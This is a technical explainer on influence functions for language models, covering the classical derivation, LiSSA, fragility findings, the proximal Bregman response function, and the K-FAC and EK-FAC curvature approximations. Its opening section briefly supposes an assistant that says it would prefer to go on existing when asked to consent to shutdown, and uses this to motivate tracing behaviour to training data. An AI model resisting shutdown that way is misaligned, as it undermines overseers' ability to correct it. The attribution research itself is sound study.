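# Influence functions for large language models with K-FAC and EK-FAC curvature approximations

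## What an influence function estimates

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one example were added to its training data or removed from it. The estimate doesn't require fitting the model again. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s for models with a handful of parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They ranked pretraining passages by how much each was estimated to have made a given answer more likely.

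A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, written together as $\theta$. The loss on a sequence is the sum over its tokens of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is near zero when those probabilities are all close to 1, and it grows as they fall. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss on that sequence changes as that parameter increases. Training lowers the loss by changing $\theta$ in many small steps against the gradient.

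Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining uses an enormous body of general text and accounts for most of what the model has learned. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, selected dataset, such as human judgments of which reply is better, and turns it into an assistant. Grosse and colleagues took some of their test dialogues from a fine-tuned assistant but computed influence only on pretrained models, so their results concern pretraining.

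Suppose an assistant, asked to consent to being shut down, replies that it would prefer to go on existing. The model might have nearly copied a passage from its training text, combined several passages, or drawn on something more general that it learned from thousands of stories. The reply alone doesn't show which. The direct test is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting a passage, training the model again, and checking whether the reply becomes less likely. For a large model, each retraining run costs millions of dollars, and there are far too many passages to test. Influence functions use a derivative to estimate the effect of removing a passage without retraining the model.

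### The classical formula

Take $N$ training examples $z_1, \dots, z_N$ and write $\mathcal{L}(z_i, \theta)$ for the loss on each. Training minimises the average loss $\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta)$ and, in the ideal case, finds its one minimum $\theta^\star$. Now give one example, $z_m$, a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathcal{J}(\theta) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta).$$

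Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ adds one more copy of the example, and $\epsilon = -1/N$ removes it. Adding or removing an example is a discrete change, but $\epsilon$ can vary continuously, so we can use calculus.

At a minimum the slope is zero, so $\nabla\mathcal{J}(\theta^\star(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star(\epsilon)) = 0$ for every small $\epsilon$. Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, setting $\epsilon = 0$ and rearranging gives

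$$\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -\mathbf{H}^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star).$$

Here $\mathbf{H}$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{J}$, which describes the curvature of the training loss around $\theta^\star$. The change in parameters is approximately this vector times $\epsilon$.

The example's gradient determines how it would move the parameters on its own, and the inverse Hessian adjusts that movement for the curvature of the loss over the rest of the data. Where the loss curves steeply, moving the parameters hurts the fit to other examples, so the example changes them little. In a flat direction, the same gradient moves them a long way. Dropping the Hessian therefore gives wrong answers even in simple cases. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, fitted a logistic regression to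 distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared helpful for recognising a test image of a 7, but including it showed that many were harmful.

As an example, we fit a single parameter $\theta$ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 6, with loss $\frac12(x-\theta)^2$ on each point. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 3. The second derivative of each point's loss is 1, so $\mathbf{H} = 1$. The gradient for the point 6 is $\theta - x = 3 - 6 = -3$. The formula gives $d\theta/d\epsilon = -1 \times (-3) = 3$, and removing the point means $\epsilon = -\frac14$, so the predicted change is $-0.75$ and the predicted new estimate is 2.25. The exact new estimate is the mean of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2.

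The formula is off by a quarter because it holds the curvature fixed. The exact solution at weight $\epsilon$ is $\theta(\epsilon) = (3 + 6\epsilon)/(1+\epsilon)$, and the formula follows the tangent to this curve at $\epsilon = 0$. Deleting the 6 removes its gradient and also its quarter of the total curvature, so the parameter moves further than the formula predicts. Koh and Liang's derivation includes the missing term, $\epsilon\nabla^2\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star)$, but drops it in the next line. Keeping it gives a change of $-0.75/(1-\frac14) = -1$, which is exactly right here. For a mean of $N$ points, the true change is $N/(N-1)$ times the predicted one, so this error is about 0.1 per cent with a thousand points and hardly matters in a large dataset.

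Nobody wants to read a list of billions of parameter changes, so the last step converts them into a change in something readable. For a language model that is the log-probability of a completion $z_c$ given a prompt $z_p$, or $f(\theta) = \log p(z_c \mid z_p;\theta)$. The prompt and completion together form the query, but only the completion's tokens count towards $f$. By the chain rule,

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top\,\mathbf{H}^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star), \qquad f(\theta^\star(\epsilon)) - f(\theta^\star) \approx \mathcal{I}_f(z_m)\,\epsilon.$$

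If the training sequence is the same text as the query, scored on the same tokens, its loss gradient is $-\nabla f$. The two minus signs cancel and the influence is positive, as it should be, since more training on a text makes that text more likely.

The raw score $\mathcal{I}_f$ is a rate per unit of weight, so it must be multiplied by $\epsilon = 1/N$ to estimate the effect of adding one sequence. The result is a change in the natural logarithm of the completion's probability. A scaled influence of 1 multiplies that probability by $e$ (about 2.7), an influence of $-1$ divides it by $e$, and an influence of 0.01 raises it by about 1 per cent. Because this is the probability of the whole completion, a factor of $e$ spread evenly over twenty tokens makes each token only about 5 per cent more likely.

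### From regression diagnostics to neural networks

The standard reference for influence functions is F. R. Hampel's 1974 paper on the influence curve in robust statistics, which studies estimates that a few bad data points cannot badly distort. Koh and Liang's history also includes Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife, a related method from 1972, and R. Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg's work on finding the observations that most affect a regression. These problems were small. One of Cook and Weisberg's examples had 24 data points and 10 parameters, few enough to invert the Hessian exactly.

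Koh and Liang brought influence functions into modern machine learning in 2017 and, in one example, used them to trace a model's errors to its training data. They trained a logistic regression to predict hospital readmission for about 20,000 diabetic patients, after removing children from the data until only four remained, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. Influence scores for a misjudged child pointed to the four training children, who were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient on the list.

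The inverse Hessian is the difficult part to compute. A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, and building and inverting it with $n$ examples takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations, according to Koh and Liang. At 52 billion parameters, the matrix would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, which no computer can store. But the formula needs only the product of the inverse with one vector, called the inverse-Hessian-vector product or IHVP. Because the Hessian is symmetric, that vector can be the query's gradient, so each query needs only one IHVP. Scoring a training example then takes only its gradient and a dot product.

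To compute the IHVP, Koh and Liang borrowed LiSSA, a method that Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, had designed for training convex models. It rests on a series that school algebra supplies for ordinary numbers: $1/c = 1 + (1-c) + (1-c)^2 + \dots$ when $c$ lies between 0 and 2. The matrix version starts from the vector $\mathbf{v}$ and repeats

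$$\mathbf{r}_j = \mathbf{v} + (\mathbf{I} - \alpha\tilde{\mathbf{H}})\,\mathbf{r}_{j-1},$$

where $\tilde{\mathbf{H}}$ is an estimate of the Hessian from a few random examples and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant small enough for the series to converge. After many steps, $\alpha\mathbf{r}_j$ approaches $\mathbf{H}^{-1}\mathbf{v}$. The method never writes the Hessian down, because software can compute the product of a Hessian with a vector for roughly the price of a gradient.

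LiSSA is slow because flat directions converge slowly. The constant $\alpha$ has to suit the steepest direction of the loss, and in a direction a thousand times flatter each step closes only a thousandth of the remaining gap. In that direction, 37 per cent of the answer is still missing after 1,000 steps, and a little under 1 per cent after 5,000. Agarwal and colleagues' bound on the running time grows with the ratio between the steepest and flattest curvature. Koh and Liang used 5,000 steps and averaged ten repeats for a model with 7,840 parameters. Grosse and colleagues report that LiSSA commonly needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, to compute the IHVP for a single query.

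### The poor fit with retraining

The derivation assumes that the loss has one minimum and that training reached it. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights satisfies both conditions, and there Koh and Liang found that predicted changes closely matched the actual changes after retraining. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, and their Hessians can have zero or negative eigenvalues. A zero eigenvalue means the Hessian has no inverse, and a negative one makes the inverse reverse direction along that eigenvector. Koh and Liang therefore added a small constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue, which is called damping. They tested this on a convolutional image classifier with 2,616 parameters that had not converged after 500,000 iterations. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the predicted changes for the 100 most influential examples still had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes.

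This result was encouraging, but it came from one very small network. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020, published 2021), Basu, Pope and Feizi repeated the comparison on bigger networks and got much worse results. They began with a tiny network on the Iris flower data, small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, which ruled out solver error. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97. Without weight decay, it fell to 0.508. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

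On the MNIST handwritten digits, they chose the test image with the highest loss, took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on it, and retrained without each one in turn. The correlation was 0.95 for the same small convolutional network, 0.83 for LeNet (44,000 parameters), 0.34 for VGG13 and 0.24 for ResNet-50. The decline was not perfectly smooth, and the correlations for the deep networks were higher on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, than on MNIST. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images, the correlations for both test images they tried were below 0.15.

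Part of the problem was the measurement used to check the estimates. On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs without removing any images, and the loss on one of their two test images dropped by 0.679. The effect of one image in 1.2 million is probably too small to detect against a change of that size. They still concluded that influence estimates in deep learning are fragile, and that view has persisted.

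### Five sources of disagreement

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split the disagreement between true retraining and the influence estimate into parts. They built a sequence of procedures that starts with true retraining and ends with the influence estimate, changing one ingredient at each step. They then deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and ran every procedure for each. They measured the difference between consecutive procedures as the average distance between the two resulting networks' outputs on the training data.

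| Link in the chain | What changes | Logistic regression | ResNet-20 on MNIST | Two-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the trained parameters instead of the original initialisation | 0.000 | 4.433 | 57.926 |
| Proximity gap | A penalty discourages moving far from the trained parameters | 0.000 | 4.061 | 30.756 |
| Non-convergence gap | The trained model's own predictions become the target | 0.000 | 4.940 | 61.675 |
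| Linearization error | A first-order formula replaces the optimisation | 0.000 | 0.001 | 5.002 |
| Solver error | LiSSA replaces an exact solution | 0.000 | 0.002 | 3.316 |

The warm-start gap exists because a network with more parameters than data has many equally good minima, and the one that training reaches depends on where it started. An influence function describes small movements around the current solution, so it predicts little about a fresh run that may reach a different minimum. Basu and colleagues had reported that retraining from scratch and from the trained parameters gave similar results, but Bae and colleagues, measuring outputs, found this gap to be among the largest in the chain for most networks. The proximity gap exists because damping adds $\lambda$ to each eigenvalue, which is the same as adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^\star\|^2$ to the training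 objective, and plain retraining has no such penalty.

The four numbers from before illustrate the non-convergence gap. Suppose the fit stops early, at 2.5 instead of 3. Resuming without the 6 takes the estimate to 2, a change of $-0.5$. But resuming with all four points would have taken it to 3, so the effect of removing the 6 is $-1$. The naive comparison gives $-0.5$ because it also includes the $+0.5$ from extra training. Bae and colleagues regard that extra training as a nuisance, and suggest that influence functions may be more useful than retraining in this respect. They also retrained twice, once with the example and once without, and took the difference. On four datasets, its correlation with the influence estimates was between 0.52 and 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for ordinary retraining from the trained parameters.

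Linearization error comes from replacing a curve with its tangent, as in the example of the mean, and solver error comes from stopping LiSSA early. Bae and colleagues describe both as at least ten times smaller than the other sources of error for most neural networks. In the ResNet column, both are well under a tenth of the others. The approximation was worst for the transformer, the only language model they tested, where linearization error is about a sixth of the smallest of the other three errors. Even there, linearization and solver error together make up only about 5 per cent of the sum of all five.

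### The proximal Bregman response function

Since the three large links reflect a different question and not a bad calculation, Bae and colleagues proposed to state the question outright and judge influence functions against that. They named it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Write $\theta^s$ for the parameters at which training actually stopped and $h(\theta, x_i)$ for the network's outputs on input $x_i$. In the form that Grosse and colleagues use, where a positive $\epsilon$ adds an example, the PBRF is

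$$\theta^s(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_{\mathcal{L}_i}\big(h(\theta,x_i),\,h(\theta^s,x_i)\big) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2 .$$

The sum over $D$ keeps the network's predictions on the training data close to what they already were. $D$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex function rises above its own tangent:

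$$D_{\mathcal{L}_i}(\hat y,\hat y^s) = \mathcal{L}_i(\hat y) - \mathcal{L}_i(\hat y^s) - \nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\hat y^s)^\top(\hat y - \hat y^s).$$

The Bregman divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the new outputs $\hat y$ equal the old outputs $\hat y^s$. For a language model's loss, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It does not depend on the true next token. In effect, the model trains on its own earlier predictions, which its original parameters already match, so non-convergence is no longer a problem.

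The term $\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta)$ moves the parameters toward a slightly better fit to the new example. The last term is the damping penalty, which keeps the parameters near $\theta^s$ even in directions that have no effect on any training prediction. Without it, the problem would have no unique solution for an overparameterised network.

The formula for influence then follows by the same steps as before. At $\epsilon = 0$ the best parameters are exactly $\theta^s$, whether or not training had converged, because both penalties are zero there. The remaining task is to find the curvature of the objective at that point. The damping penalty contributes $\lambda\mathbf{I}$. For the divergence, the chain rule gives two pieces. One is $\mathbf{J}^\top\mathbf{H}_{\hat y}\mathbf{J}$, where the Jacobian $\mathbf{J}$ records how each output responds to each parameter and $\mathbf{H}_{\hat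 y}$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs alone. The other multiplies the network's own curvature by the slope of $D$ with respect to the outputs, and that slope is zero at $\hat y = \hat y^s$. So the second piece vanishes, and the result is

$$\frac{d\theta^s}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -(\mathbf{G}+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^s), \qquad \mathbf{G} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{J}^\top\mathbf{H}_{\hat y}\mathbf{J}\big].$$

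$\mathbf{G}$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which equals the ordinary Hessian when the network's outputs are linear in its parameters. It omits the part of the Hessian that can produce negative eigenvalues, and because the loss is convex in the outputs, $\mathbf{G}$ has none. $\mathbf{G} + \lambda\mathbf{I}$ is therefore invertible for any $\lambda > 0$. Practitioners had already used $\mathbf{G}$ as a convenient substitute for the Hessian, but under the PBRF formulation it gives the exact derivative of a well-defined quantity. More recent work such as *Steering by Influence* (2026) justifies it this way.

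Damping changes the answer, however. With $\lambda = 0.5$ in the mean example, the derivative falls from 3 to $3/1.5 = 2$, and the predicted estimate after removing the 6 is 2.5 instead of 2.25. In a network, directions with curvature much smaller than $\lambda$ contribute far less than they would without damping. Bae and colleagues found that stronger damping makes the solver and the linear approximation more accurate but moves the target further from retraining. They used 0.001 in most experiments and 0.01 for the transformer, so the choice is partly a matter of judgment.

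For five networks on MNIST, the influence estimates had correlations between $-0.55$ and 0.45 with the change in test loss after retraining from the original initialisation, but between 0.81 and 0.99 with the change under the PBRF. The deleted examples were random, and most random examples have tiny effects that retraining noise can swamp. Basu and colleagues had instead tested the 40 examples with the highest scores, which probably explains some of the difference between the two sets of retraining results. The rank correlations with the PBRF were also weaker for some networks, at 0.52 for LeNet and about 0.76 for ResNet-20 and VGG13, which matters because influence functions are mainly used to rank training examples.

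The PBRF is clearly useful for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled data. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of a small MNIST training set, then ranked the images by their PBRF influence on themselves. Checking the top 20 per cent turned up more than 80 per cent of the corrupted examples, and influence functions did similarly well. Explaining why a language model acquired a behaviour, however, might require a faithful account of training from scratch, which finding bad labels does not. The PBRF describes a small adjustment to a finished model, and Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss the formation of complex circuits and large reorganisations of the network's representations. They state that they did not test how well it captures the training phenomena they ultimately cared about. The 2022 paper by Bae and colleagues also did not end the argument about the fragility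 results. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) still described the cause as unclear and re-examined the validation procedures.

The PBRF also doesn't reduce the computation needed. $\mathbf{G}+\lambda\mathbf{I}$ has as many entries as the Hessian, and LiSSA would still need thousands of steps for each query. Scaling to billions of parameters required a faster way to compute the inverse, so Grosse and colleagues approximated each layer's block of $\mathbf{G}$ with a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices.

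## How K-FAC and EK-FAC make the curvature matrix invertible

*Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC as a way to train neural networks faster. Plain gradient descent makes slow progress when the loss is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of a curvature matrix corrects for this, and influence functions need the same kind of product, an IHVP.

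By 2015, some optimizers already used a good curvature matrix, but each of their updates could take hundreds of steps of an iterative solver. Martens and Grosse estimated that these optimizers needed around 100 updates for most problems, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for methods that kept only the diagonal of the matrix. Martens and Grosse wanted an approximation that was much better than a diagonal but could still be inverted directly.

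A different group introduced EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, also to speed up training. George, Laurent and colleagues, from MILA at the Université de Montréal and Facebook AI Research, presented it in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018).

K-FAC arguably suits influence estimation better than optimization, which it was designed for. An optimizer changes the parameters at every step, so the curvature keeps changing. Martens and Grosse therefore kept running averages that gradually gave less weight to old data. Inverting the matrices could take up most of the computation in a step, so they did it only once every 20 steps and accepted slightly worse updates in between. In influence estimation, the model's parameters are fixed, so the matrices need to be fitted and inverted only once for all queries. This is why Grosse and colleagues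 call the computation needed for inversion "inconsequential" here.

An optimizer can correct a poor step using the next gradient. Martens and Grosse also rescaled each proposed step using the exact curvature along it, and without this rescaling the steps were poor unless the damping was very strong. Influence estimation has no next step, so an error in the inverse directly affects the ranking of training sequences. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Hessians Matter* that some of K-FAC's approximations have useful properties that are specific to optimization. We therefore can't judge K-FAC's accuracy for influence from its performance in training.

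### Why the labels come from the model

The matrix to invert is $\mathbf{G}+\lambda\mathbf{I}$, where $\mathbf{G} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{J}^\top\mathbf{H}_{\hat y}\mathbf{J}]$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian and $\lambda$ is the damping that the PBRF requires. K-FAC requires writing $\mathbf{G}$ as an average of outer products of gradients. The outer product of a vector $\mathbf{v}$ with itself, $\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^\top$, is the square matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $v_iv_j$.

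The two forms are equal because of a property of the loss. A language model computes one score for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ with the softmax function. The Hessian of the loss with respect to the scores is $\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{p}) - \mathbf{p}\mathbf{p}^\top$. Now draw a token $\hat y$ at random from $\mathbf{p}$ and take the gradient of $\log p(\hat y)$ with respect to the scores. This gradient is $\mathbf{e}_{\hat y}-\mathbf{p}$, where $\mathbf{e}_{\hat y}$ has a 1 in the position of the drawn token and 0 elsewhere. Its mean is zero, and its covariance is exactly $\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{p}) - \mathbf{p}\mathbf{p}^\top$. Carrying the gradient back to the parameters multiplies it by $\mathbf{J}^\top$, so

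$$\mathbf{G} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{D}\theta\,\mathcal{D}\theta^\top\big], \qquad \mathcal{D}\theta = \nabla_\theta\log p(\hat y\mid x,\theta), \quad \hat y \text{ drawn from the model.}$$

The right-hand side is the Fisher information matrix. Grosse and colleagues call $\mathcal{D}\theta$ a pseudo-gradient because its labels don't come from the training data. To compute it, they feed real text through the network, sample a next token at each position from the predicted probabilities, and backpropagate as if the sampled tokens were the correct ones. The sampled tokens serve only as labels, and the input at every position is still the real text.

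Using the token that actually came next gives a different matrix, though it would be simpler because the training code already computes that token's gradient. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens and the model gives one of them a probability of 0.99. The loss has a curvature of $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$ with respect to that token's score. The gradient has size 0.01 if the likely token comes next and 0.99 if the other one does. Weighting the squared gradients by the model's probabilities gives the correct curvature, $0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9801 = 0.0099$. Using the real token gives 0.0001 if it was the likely one, which is 99 times too small, or 0.9801 if it wasn't, which is 99 times too large.

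Over many examples these errors cancel if the real tokens occur as often as the model predicts. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argue in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that models are unlikely to meet this condition in practice. The version with real labels is confusingly called the "empirical Fisher", although it isn't an empirical estimate of the Fisher matrix. For example, when we fit a single parameter to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, the gradients at the best value, 3, were 2, 1, 0 and $-3$. Their squares average 3.5, while the true curvature is 1.

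It is easy to mistakenly use the empirical Fisher instead of the true Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues note that others had re-implemented K-FAC with the empirical Fisher, and George and colleagues used it in all their EK-FAC experiments, although their derivation holds for either matrix. Martens and Grosse had warned against it in a footnote, and *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) also judges it considerably less useful as a curvature matrix than the true Fisher.

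Sampling the labels makes the estimate noisy. Averaging over every possible next token would remove this noise but would need far more computation, so Martens and Grosse drew one label per input and found that this gave a good enough estimate. Most later work does the same, though *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) lists the single sample as a possible source of error.

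### One layer as a product of two small matrices

A single layer of the network receives a vector $\mathbf{a}$ of $M$ input activations and multiplies it by a weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ with $P$ rows and $M$ columns. This gives a vector of $P$ outputs, $\mathbf{s} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{a}$. A nonlinear function then acts on $\mathbf{s}$. If the layer also adds a constant to each output, we can append a 1 to $\mathbf{a}$ and treat the constants as one more column of $\mathbf{W}$.

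The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies input $j$ and adds the result to output $i$. Write $\mathbf{g}$ for the pseudo-gradient with respect to $\mathbf{s}$. A small increase in $W_{ij}$ raises $s_i$ by $a_j$ times that increase, so the pseudo-gradient for this weight is $g_ia_j$. For the whole layer,

$$\mathcal{D}\mathbf{W} = \mathbf{g}\,\mathbf{a}^\top.$$

So the layer's gradient has $MP$ entries, but $M+P$ numbers determine all of them. Stacking the columns of $\mathcal{D}\mathbf{W}$ into one vector gives $\mathcal{D}\theta_\ell = \mathbf{a}\otimes\mathbf{g}$, where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product. The product $\mathbf{A}\otimes\mathbf{B}$ replaces each entry $A_{ij}$ of $\mathbf{A}$ with the block $A_{ij}\mathbf{B}$. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, warn that papers usually stack columns while code usually stacks rows,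 which swaps the order of the two factors. They wrote the tutorial partly because K-FAC code is hard to test.

K-FAC's first simplification is to treat layers separately. It divides $\mathbf{G}$ into blocks, one for each pair of layers, then keeps the blocks that pair a layer with itself and sets the rest to zero. This would be exact if the pseudo-gradients of different layers were uncorrelated. The resulting matrix can be inverted by inverting each layer's block separately.

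Hong and colleagues explain that the discarded blocks measure how similarly two layers affect the model's outputs. These blocks are not small in general. Martens and Grosse trained a network with layers of 20 units on shrunken images of digits and found that the curvature matrix had large entries outside the diagonal blocks, but its inverse, which influence estimates use, was much closer to block-diagonal. They explain this by noting that each row of an inverse covariance matrix contains, up to scale, the coefficients of the best linear prediction of one variable from all the others. The most useful predictors of one weight's gradient are probably the gradients of other weights in its own layer, followed by those in adjacent layers. Martens and Grosse also built a more accurate version that includes adjacent layers, but influence estimates use the simpler one.

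Some theory also supports treating layers separately. Hong and colleagues cite a result that the off-diagonal blocks become negligible compared with the diagonal ones as the number of output classes grows, and a language model's output classes are its tens of thousands of possible next tokens. But the result covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, at random initialisation, so it may not hold for a trained language model.

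A single layer's block is still enormous, so K-FAC simplifies it further. The exact block is

$$\mathbf{G}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{a}\otimes\mathbf{g})(\mathbf{a}\otimes\mathbf{g})^\top\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{a}\mathbf{a}^\top\otimes\mathbf{g}\mathbf{g}^\top\big].$$

K-FAC replaces the average of the product with the product of the averages:

$$\mathbf{G}_\ell \approx \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}\mathbf{a}^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{g}\mathbf{g}^\top] = \mathbf{A}\otimes\mathbf{S}.$$

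$\mathbf{A}$ is an $M \times M$ matrix that describes which inputs tend to be active together, and $\mathbf{S}$ is a $P \times P$ matrix that describes which outputs tend to have large gradients together. Both are averages, so a computer can update them one batch at a time without storing the data, and their size does not depend on the amount of data.

The replacement would be exact if activations were independent of gradients. Martens and Grosse called it "a major approximation" and doubted that it would become exact under any realistic assumptions. They derived a formula for the error, which is zero when activations and gradients are jointly Gaussian, but they knew of no reason to expect that in a real network. In their small network, the approximation still reproduced what they called the coarse structure of the exact matrix.

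With the block in this form, the inverse is easy. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, $(\mathbf{A}\otimes\mathbf{S})^{-1} = \mathbf{A}^{-1}\otimes\mathbf{S}^{-1}$. To multiply it by a vector $\mathbf{v}$, rearrange the vector into a matrix $\mathbf{V}$ with the same shape as $\mathbf{W}$. Then

$$(\mathbf{A}\otimes\mathbf{S})^{-1}\mathbf{v} = \mathrm{vec}\big(\mathbf{S}^{-1}\,\mathbf{V}\,\mathbf{A}^{-1}\big),$$

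where vec stacks the columns of a matrix into a vector. Inverting the full block would take on the order of $(MP)^3$ operations, and the two small inverses take on the order of $M^3+P^3$. Nobody ever has to write down the full block or its inverse.

### What the product form gets wrong

Consider a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and so four weights. Three quarters of the time, only input 1 is active and only output 1 has a gradient. The rest of the time, only input 2 is active and only output 2 has a gradient, as might happen if half of the layer's units handled prose and the other half computer code. The pair $(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{g})$ is then $(\mathbf{e}_1,\mathbf{e}_1)$ with probability $\frac34$ and $(\mathbf{e}_2,\mathbf{e}_2)$ with probability $\frac14$, where $\mathbf{e}_1=(1,0)$ and $\mathbf{e}_2=(0,1)$. The sign of $\mathbf{g}$ would vary with the sampled label, but we can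 ignore it because $\mathbf{g}$ appears twice in every product.

The vector $\mathbf{a}\otimes\mathbf{g}$ is $(1,0,0,0)$ in the prose case and $(0,0,0,1)$ in the code case. The exact block is therefore diagonal, with eigenvalues $\frac34, 0, 0, \frac14$. For K-FAC, $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{S}$ are both diagonal with entries $\frac34$ and $\frac14$, so their Kronecker product has eigenvalues $\frac9{16}, \frac3{16}, \frac3{16}, \frac1{16}$.

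The middle two entries are for the weights that link input 1 to output 2 and input 2 to output 1. No example produces a gradient on these weights, so changing them doesn't affect the loss and their true curvature is zero. K-FAC gives them a curvature of $\frac3{16}$ because input 1 is often active and output 2 sometimes has a gradient, and the two matrices contain no information about whether these happen together.

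### EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues

EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions and measures the curvature along each one again. Write the eigendecompositions of the two factors as $\mathbf{A} = \mathbf{Q}_A\mathbf{\Lambda}_A\mathbf{Q}_A^\top$ and $\mathbf{S} = \mathbf{Q}_S\mathbf{\Lambda}_S\mathbf{Q}_S^\top$, where the columns of each $\mathbf{Q}$ are eigenvectors and each $\mathbf{\Lambda}$ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. The decomposition carries over to the Kronecker product:

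$$\mathbf{A}\otimes\mathbf{S} = (\mathbf{Q}_A\otimes\mathbf{Q}_S)(\mathbf{\Lambda}_A\otimes\mathbf{\Lambda}_S)(\mathbf{Q}_A\otimes\mathbf{Q}_S)^\top.$$

Each of the $MP$ eigenvalues in the middle is an eigenvalue of $\mathbf{A}$ times an eigenvalue of $\mathbf{S}$. This is a tight restriction, and nothing forces us to accept it. A diagonal matrix with $MP$ entries takes only as much memory as the layer's own weights, so we can store every eigenvalue separately. George and colleagues therefore replaced $\mathbf{\Lambda}_A\otimes\mathbf{\Lambda}_S$ with a diagonal matrix $\mathbf{\Lambda}$ whose entries are

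$$\Lambda_{kk} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big((\mathbf{Q}_A\otimes\mathbf{Q}_S)^\top\mathcal{D}\theta_\ell\big)_k^2\Big].$$

The formula rotates each pseudo-gradient into the eigenvector basis, squares its coordinates, and averages the squares over the data. Grosse and colleagues print it without the transpose, which appears to be a typo, because the rotation requires the transpose when the eigenvectors are columns.

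The rotation turns $\mathbf{a}$ into $\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{Q}_A^\top\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ into $\mathbf{g}' = \mathbf{Q}_S^\top\mathbf{g}$. For the direction that pairs input $j$ with output $i$, K-FAC's eigenvalue is $\mathbb{E}[a_j'^2]\,\mathbb{E}[g_i'^2]$ and EK-FAC's is $\mathbb{E}[a_j'^2\,g_i'^2]$. Only EK-FAC's eigenvalue depends on whether large activations and large gradients occur on the same examples.

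Fitting EK-FAC takes one pass over the data to estimate $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{S}$, an eigendecomposition of each, and a second pass to estimate the eigenvalues (*Under the Influence*, 2026). These passes can use a sample of the data, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) estimates the EK-FAC eigenvalues on its entire fine-tuning set.

George and colleagues proved that EK-FAC's eigenvalues give the smallest possible sum of squared errors over the entries of $\mathbf{G}_\ell$ for these eigenvectors. Rotating a matrix doesn't change the sum of its squared entries, so we can compare $\mathbf{G}_\ell$ with its approximation after rotating both into the eigenvector directions. There the approximation is diagonal, so the choice of eigenvalues affects only the error on the diagonal. EK-FAC's eigenvalues equal the diagonal entries of the rotated $\mathbf{G}_\ell$, which makes that error zero.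 K-FAC uses the same eigenvectors, so EK-FAC is at least as close to $\mathbf{G}_\ell$ as K-FAC is by this measure.

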